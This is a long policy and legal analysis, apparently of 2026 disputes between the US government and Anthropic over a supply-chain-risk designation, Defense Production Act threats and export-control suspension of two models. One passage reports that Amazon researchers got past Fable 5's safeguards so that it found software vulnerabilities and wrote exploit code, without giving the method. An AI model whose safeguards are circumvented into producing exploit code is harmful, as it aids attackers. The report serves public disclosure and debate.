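Support for Anthropic extended well beyond the AI industry. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, free-speech groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. But at the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges sounded sympathetic to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk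 Label* quotes Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

### Lin's judgment of 27 August

In a 59-page judgment, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. But she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and cleared a few agencies that had taken no action or only provisional steps.

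Lin based her reading of Section 3252 on the words "adversary" and "subvert". She held that Congress aimed the law at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in a negotiation, which is close to the opposite of sabotage. She wrote that a supplier that "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms" does not thereby become an adversary of the United States. She accepted that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions of security risks, but found no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

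She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he told Congress that none were available and did not discuss any. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, although its lawyers would not agree to an injunction against the order.

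Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. According to that evidence, a deployed copy of Claude does not change, Anthropic cannot see what users type, and a new version is installed only after the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers have tested it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. A week after his first declaration on the point, Michael filed another that replaced the warning about a mid-operation shutdown with one about updates. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon decides whether to install an update.

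This mistake led to Lin's finding on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. If Hegseth had shown Anthropic the memo before he acted, the company could have corrected the mistake quickly. Lin found no emergency that excused him from showing Anthropic the memo first.

The judge set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and made the block on Trump's ban permanent. The FASCSA designation was not part of the case before her.

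### The appeal decision of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented.

The majority reached the opposite result under FASCSA, which applies to "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The remaining question was whether the company might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review, Katsas held that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, because the training changes the model's design and operation. He found that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, so the company's reasons did not matter. The majority acknowledged that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that FASCSA, unlike Section 3252, does not require one.

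The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but the courts contradict each other on the Constitution. Katsas found that a chance to object after the designation was enough, given the government's need to act quickly. He also found no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, in Law360). That argument is hard to reconcile with how widely the majority's definition could apply. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample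 for a forecast. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote.

### Does a trained-in limit make a product a security risk?

The government's winning argument has three premises:

1. By training Claude to decline certain tasks, Anthropic changes how the product functions.
2. A product changed in this way may fail during a military operation.
3. FASCSA covers such changes whatever the supplier's reasons.

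Training changes how Claude functions. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But all training changes how a model functions, including the training that makes it useful. If that counts as manipulation, every AI developer manipulates its product. The majority could reply that meeting the definition is only one of several requirements, since the secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

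The majority's reasoning depends on training, but most of the dispute was about a contract. Lin described the military's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. If she is right, it is unclear how far anyone had trained the two red lines into the model that the military used.

The government's most persuasive point is that a model could fail in use. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's evidence that it cannot interfere with an installed model does not fully answer him, because the model can still refuse a request in a situation nobody tested, and soldiers may be the first to encounter that situation.

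Still, this is true of every language model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was signing up Anthropic's competitors at the time. It therefore needed a reason to treat Anthropic differently, and it offered distrust. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) gives a better version of that reason, which is that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas making a similar point, that the Pentagon reasonably feared future changes to Claude's design. A careful buyer might well reject a product for that reason, but it's less obvious that the buyer should also be able to stop its contractors from using the product in their work for it.

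The dispute over motive is about how to read a list of verbs. Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive tampering. The majority's reading makes those earlier words almost pointless, since any sabotage of a product also manipulates it. Katsas has a fair answer, which is that Congress could have copied the wording of Section 3252 when it passed FASCSA, but replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". A system failure is also just as bad for a commander when the supplier meant well.

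Henderson's reading seems the stronger of the two, mainly because of what follows from the alternative. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The commentary in National Law Review extends the concern to any company that can cut off its online software when a customer doesn't pay, since it could "deny" the government access, and to any company that can send out updates, since it could "manipulate" its application. Nearly all modern software can be cut off or updated in these ways.

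Even a real risk justifies exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Ending the contract looks like such a measure, particularly as Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Katsas thought that ending it for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose a "clean break" over a slow, system-by-system review of Claude's uses. His point about reputation is doubtful, because customers expect suppliers to lose contracts, but very few companies carry an official finding that they endanger national security. An ordinary termination also does not control what other contractors may use.

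### Was it retaliation?

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say. To win, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could then win only by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

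The government first argued that there was no speech to protect, only a contract negotiation. Lin rejected this, citing *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on companies to drop an advocacy group as outside the First Amendment merely because it targeted "business practices and relationships". Lin used the case only for that point. The pressure in *Vullo* more closely resembles Hegseth's post, which told thousands of private companies to break with Anthropic, but the government had already stopped defending that order. *Vullo* also can't settle the dispute over motive, because the justices had to take the allegations as true, while Anthropic had to prove its case.

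Nobody contested the deterrent effect. In a brief that Lin cites, 38 people who work on AI wrote that the government's actions chill professional debate about the risks of AI.

The two courts disagreed about why the government excluded Anthropic. Lin relied on what officials had said. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Katsas relied on the history of the relationship. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic. In his view, the exclusion came when Anthropic refused a contract term, and the refusal was the cause.

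The timing of the punishment, one day after Amodei's public statement, is weaker evidence than Lin allows. Hegseth had set the deadline on 24 February, before the statement, and his only condition was that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, not that it stay silent. The stronger evidence on timing is that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers in January and February.

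Katsas's explanation also has a gap. If the refusal caused the designation, accepting the term should have prevented it. Yet the government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as a concession that signing would not have been enough. But Michael was still trying to get a signature in his email of 4 March, which suggests that it would have been. Lin's explanation is that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic while still seeking a deal in private.

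Her finding is most convincing for the measures that only she reviewed. A disagreement over autonomous weapons may explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop or why a defence contractor could not use the model for its own accounts. The refusal alone could plausibly explain the FASCSA designation, which reaches only the Pentagon's own supply chain, although Michael's complaints about the press make it hard to be sure. When Lin's court asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, he would not answer yes or no.

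### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic estimated that if every measure stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. The government did not rebut the estimate in court. By September, Military Times reported, the company was claiming the designation had already cost it billions. All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from high estimates of its losses.

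The government pointed to Anthropic's growth, and Katsas noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked most of the measures. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout that period. Anthropic could evidently prosper without the Pentagon, so the real threat to the company came from Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's ban.

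More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, according to its evidence. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several law firms suggested that clients with Pentagon contracts reconsider their ties to Anthropic. All this happened before the injunction of 26 March, so the unlawful order changed how some companies behaved within a month.

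Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos, a new model that it offered to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials on 17 April, and around the same time news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin thought nobody would seek such help from a company they truly believed to be a saboteur. Officials can distrust a supplier and still want its best product, especially for a defensive task they can supervise. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was telling another court that Anthropic's models were too risky for its systems.

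| From | Still barred | Blocked by Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | All federal agencies' use, all business between military contractors and Anthropic, and supply to the Pentagon under both statutes | Nothing |
| 26 March | Supply to the Pentagon, and contractors' use in Pentagon work, under FASCSA | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation, for the length of the case |
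| 27 August | The same | The same measures, permanently unless a higher court reverses her |
| 25 September | The same, now with the D.C. Circuit's approval | The same |

The 180-day period for removing Claude from Pentagon systems ended on 1 September. The removal was apparently unfinished on 25 September, when the Associated Press reported that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue it.

Contractors may go further than the law requires. The standard FASCSA clause forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The commentary in National Law Review raises the question of whether that covers an accounting or personnel system built on Claude that supports the contract only indirectly, or a purchased tool that includes Claude. Many companies use the same staff and software for military and civilian work, and the government has been asking them to certify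 that they do not use Anthropic's products. Some may decide it is safest to drop Claude altogether, which would give Hegseth much of the boycott that Lin struck down.

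## Legal orders to supply, build or keep secret

Before Hegseth excluded Anthropic from military work, he threatened to make the company do that work on his terms. A developer can usually protect itself in a contract dispute by refusing to sell, but a legal order takes away that option. Congress has never passed a law for commandeering an AI company, so the government would have to rely on powers meant for steel mills, telephone networks and patent applications.

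| Power | What the government must show | What it can demand | Who reviews it | May the company speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Defense Production Act) | The president thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Delivery before other customers | Ordinary federal courts | Yes, unless the work is classified |
| Allocation order (same act) | The same, plus scarcity if the order controls a whole market | Materials, services or facilities, on the president's conditions | Ordinary federal courts | Yes, unless the work is classified |
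| Information demand (same act) | A need for the information to administer or enforce the act | Reports, records and inspections | Ordinary federal courts | Yes |
| Order under the All Writs Act of 1789 | No other law covers the matter, and the help is necessary and not too burdensome | Help in carrying out another court order, such as a search warrant | The judge who issues it, then higher courts | Usually, unless the judge seals the case |
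| Foreign surveillance directive | The surveillance targets foreigners abroad under approved procedures | Users' data and help in collecting it | A secret court | No |
| Invention secrecy order | A defence agency believes publication would harm national security | Silence about an invention in a patent application | The commerce secretary, on appeal | No |

### What the Defense Production Act allows

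The Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War, lets the government issue priority orders. Under such an order, a developer short of computing power would have to run the military's requests before those of its other customers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the act's workhorse, and agencies already use it to buy software.

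An allocation order goes much further. The president can require a company to accept a contract and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers appropriate. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, it has barely used the power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

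The president has to show very little to issue an order under the Defense Production Act. Only orders that control the general distribution of a material require him to find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) wrongly presents these findings as conditions for every order. The Pentagon could have made a decent case for scarcity in February 2026. Claude was then the only frontier AI tool available in classified settings, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank. The case would have been much weaker by May, when the Pentagon had lined up other suppliers.

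A company that wilfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives could go to prison for up to a year. Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

The information power is milder, because the developer still makes its own decisions about the model. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their training plans, their safety test results, and who held the weights and how they protected them. Some Republicans called even this overreach. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could still use the power behind it. Officials must generally keep what they collect confidential, which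 protects trade secrets but also means that outside evaluators could not have read the safety results.

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves that date to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap spending law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, although they can arguably place new orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

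The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would renew the law until 2031 but let the president issue priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because dozens of national emergencies are usually in force and a president can declare another at any time. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing an information demand from $10,000 to $100,000. The House also included a renewal to 2031 in its annual defence bill, which passed by four votes, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Congress had not agreed on a final version by mid-November.

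### The threat of February 2026

Accounts of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on 24 February differ on what Hegseth wanted to compel. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to use the DPA to keep using the software even if the company disagreed. A source told Salon (2026) that Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to produce a model that suited him. The Center for American Progress cites a report that he demanded a signed document granting "full access" to the model, which might include its weights. The government never issued an order, so outsiders can't be sure which of these it intended. Rozenshtein thinks the contract terms were the most likely target.

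Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Presidents usually rely on industry's cooperation when they invoke the act. In June 2026, for instance, Trump used it to increase munitions production through voluntary agreements with defence companies, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

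Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile the DPA threat with the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The first implies that the military can't do without Claude, and the second that Claude is too dangerous to keep. An official could sincerely believe that a product is essential and its supplier unreliable, but that would be a reason to compel the supplier rather than exclude it, since exclusion would make the shortage worse.

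Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favour of the designation. The administration doesn't appear to have explained why. A compulsory order would have kept the Pentagon dependent on a company it distrusted, and Anthropic could have gone to court within days. Rozenshtein had argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change behaviour. The threat didn't change Anthropic's behaviour, but it is harder to know whether it made other developers more willing to sign, since they were negotiating with the same officials at the time.

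### Delivering an existing model on new terms

The mildest demand would have been for Anthropic to supply the same Claude the military already used, but without the usage policy. The government could argue that this changes only the contract, not the model's weights or capabilities. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

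Commerce Department rules help Anthropic a little, because a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the department can direct otherwise, and under the allocation power the president can set the conditions himself. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the DPA applies to AI, wrote that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favours the government.

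This demand was mild, but if Lin was right that the military's usage policy was only a contractual limit, an order removing the contract terms might have given the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted without anyone retraining the model.

### Handing over the weights

An order for the weights would have a more lasting effect, because the government could then alter the model without asking the developer. The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government could instead classify the weights as "materials", which the act defines to include some technical information, and allocate a copy to itself. Or it could claim that the weights are information it needs to administer the act. Either reading would use a general clause to restore a power that Congress chose not to renew,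 and it isn't clear that any court would accept that.

A president might instead claim the authority to take the weights without any statute. Harry Truman claimed such authority over steel in April 1952 when, hours before a strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. He argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea. The DPA's requisition power was still in force, but the government's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis and relied on the president's constitutional authority. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

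Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who took a developer's weights on his own authority would face the same objection, and the developer could point to the lapse of 1953. *Youngstown* would help the developer less against an order that cites the DPA, because the dispute would then be over what the statute permits.

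Another law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers plants, mines and other facilities, so it would apply more easily to a data centre than to a file of weights. Even a lawful taking would require compensation, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Compensation for a frontier model could reach many billions of dollars.

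### Retraining a model to stop refusing

Here the developer's engineers would have to train the model further until it carried out requests it now declines. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing model with different contract terms does.

It is uncertain whether the DPA covers new products. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can force companies to accept orders for things those companies don't ordinarily make. He argues that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules also let companies reject orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and the Supreme Court recently struck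 down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground, as Rozenshtein notes.

The government could also argue from the text, because the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining Claude might qualify. It could add that Anthropic already sells something similar. In June 2025 the company announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Much of the case would depend on how broadly the judge described that product. A judge who called it "customised models for the military" could conclude that the Pentagon was just ordering another one. Anthropic would describe it more narrowly, since selling some custom models doesn't mean agreeing to build any model a customer wants, and the company has never offered a Claude trained to run autonomous weapons.

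A developer could also claim that forced retraining is compelled speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. If a developer's choices about what its model will say are editorial choices, the government can't dictate them either. The Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

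The speech claim seems weakest for the uses the Pentagon cared about. A model that ranks targets or sorts location records performs a task for one customer, and nobody would read its output as Anthropic's opinion. Anthropic's best answer is that the same model also produces text about ethics and politics, and that engineers may not be able to remove one kind of refusal without changing its other responses.

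Officials threatened to make Anthropic redesign its safety features but never issued the order. Jones Walker, a law firm, calls the threat "likely the most expansive act of government AI regulation in United States history". That is too strong for a threat alone, but the firm has a point that an official would be setting a product's safety design by ultimatum, without a public rulemaking or a vote in Congress.

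The closest precedent is Apple's dispute with the FBI. After a shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015, investigators could not unlock an iPhone one of the attackers had used. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act, to write software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated guesses at the passcode. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the act did not give the judge this power and that ordering it to write code compelled speech.

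Two weeks later a judge in New York refused a similar request in another case, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". In California the government got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request in March, so no court ruled on Apple's objections there. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its own technical experts before telling the court that it needed Apple. Officials can be wrong about what is necessary, and in this case Apple's resistance gave the government time to find another way into the phone.

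The DPA would give the government a stronger position than the FBI had, because it expressly authorises some compulsion. A court would still probably reject an order to retrain, mainly because Congress hasn't clearly authorised one. A court might decide differently in wartime, given how readily the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in April 2026. The order would also be hard to enforce, because engineers could resign rather than do the work, as some at Apple told the *New York Times* in 2016 that they might.

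### Orders that a company may not discuss

Apple published a letter to its customers on the day of the order, and other technology companies soon backed it in court. Yahoo could not make a similar public appeal in 2007, when the government directed it to hand over users' communications for foreign intelligence under the Protect America Act. Yahoo refused and went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to argue that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The government gave the judge classified material that Yahoo's lawyers could not see.

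Yahoo lost its legal challenge in April 2008. It asked to delay compliance during its appeal, and the government sought fines of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. The fines would have totaled about $26 million in the first four weeks and about $420 million in the next four. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeals court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 without naming the company. The public did not learn that it was Yahoo until 2013.

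The government had good reasons for secrecy, since a public directive could have warned the people under surveillance. Judges reviewed the directives and found the safeguards adequate. But Yahoo had to pay for the challenge without public support, and its users could not contest an order they didn't know about. The Supreme Court made such challenges even harder in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when it dismissed a lawsuit because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

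In 2008, Congress replaced the expired Protect America Act with a similar power, known as Section 702. A chatbot developer holds private conversations much as an email company does, so it could plausibly receive a Section 702 directive. Companies that receive one must also give "assistance" with the surveillance. It is unclear whether that could include changing a model, for example to flag certain users, and a secret court might be the first to decide.

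Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may inspect patent applications. If one of them believes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors may claim compensation and appeal to the commerce secretary, who belongs to the same administration as the defence agencies.

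In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act on an encryption device he had tried to patent. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. The act gives the government less power over frontier AI developers, because they keep many of their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

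Classified contracts are a more likely way to silence a developer. Except for nuclear weapons information, the government can generally classify only what it owns, produces or controls, so it can't simply classify a company's own research. But a developer that accepts classified work agrees to keep that work secret. If the Pentagon ordered a retrained model under such a contract, directors and safety staff without security clearances could not examine the order or test the retrained model. The congressional committees that oversee the military could ask about the model only if they knew it existed. An outside evaluator would still be testing the public version, and could accurately report that it refused requests the retrained model might accept.

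## Government control over which models are released

In June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had launched three days earlier, whereas a Defense Production Act order would make a developer supply a model. Anthropic cut off every customer worldwide within hours, and most waited more than two weeks to regain access.

There is an obvious safety case for letting a state block a release. Criminals and foreign spies can use a public model as easily as anyone else, and withdrawing the model does not undo the harm once they have learned something dangerous from it. But officials can also use that power to punish a company they dislike, or to make it promise things that have little to do with the danger.

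### A voluntary order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, has the director of the NSA use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May set the period at 90 days, and an earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

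Trump specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Developers can therefore skip the review without breaking any rule, but those that take part have no claim under the order if officials prolong the review or refuse to approve a customer.

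### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 went to a few members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair security flaws. The next day Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

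Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened next. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow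 weakness. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for a pause and Anthropic thought the evidence didn't justify one.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, but did not specify the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and kept its older models running.

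The government first relaxed its controls on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls. Some early reports wrongly said that access had returned on 18 or 19 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which had published the claim, corrected it on 22 June.

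### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

US export controls usually apply to things that leave the country, but the "deemed export" rule also covers the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's home country. For example, if a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

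Lutnick's order barred access by foreign nationals even inside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses, a crude but quick way to restrict access from abroad, would not have been enough. Because the order was already in force, access by a single Canadian student in Boston could have put the company in breach. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

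Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence, without making a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The legal basis for Lutnick's letter was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered every foreigner and identified no such use. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

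The government's best reply is that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the same regulations exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing compiled software a "release", it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

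Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, because the existing controls had not traditionally covered it. The government therefore seems to have a strong case for controlling the model's weights, but a weak one for restricting ordinary use of a chatbot.

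No court had ruled on these points when the controls ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger must argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

### What changed before the models came back

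Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more innocent coding requests. Anthropic maintains that the technique was never very dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Sacks said the same weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Outsiders who haven't seen Amazon's report can't tell who is right.

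When members of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported their opinion, and the researchers may have become more confident during the two weeks of talks. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

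The order is also poorly suited to the problem, because a criminal in Ohio can bypass safeguards as well as a foreign spy can. A ban based on nationality makes sense mainly as a quick way to force a model offline. Export law is much better suited to a second concern reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. But that would be a reason to restrict Mythos, not Fable 5.

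Besides a better filter, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

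The letter of 12 June was plainly an override. The promises are closer to capture, though a test before release is a mild form of influence if the developer still decides whether to release the model. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls on both models had ended, it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, which is a stronger sign of capture.

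### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On the day that Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. It did so at the administration's request, apparently without a formal order. Axios reports that OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. But OpenAI's main competitor had lost two models in one evening two weeks earlier, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

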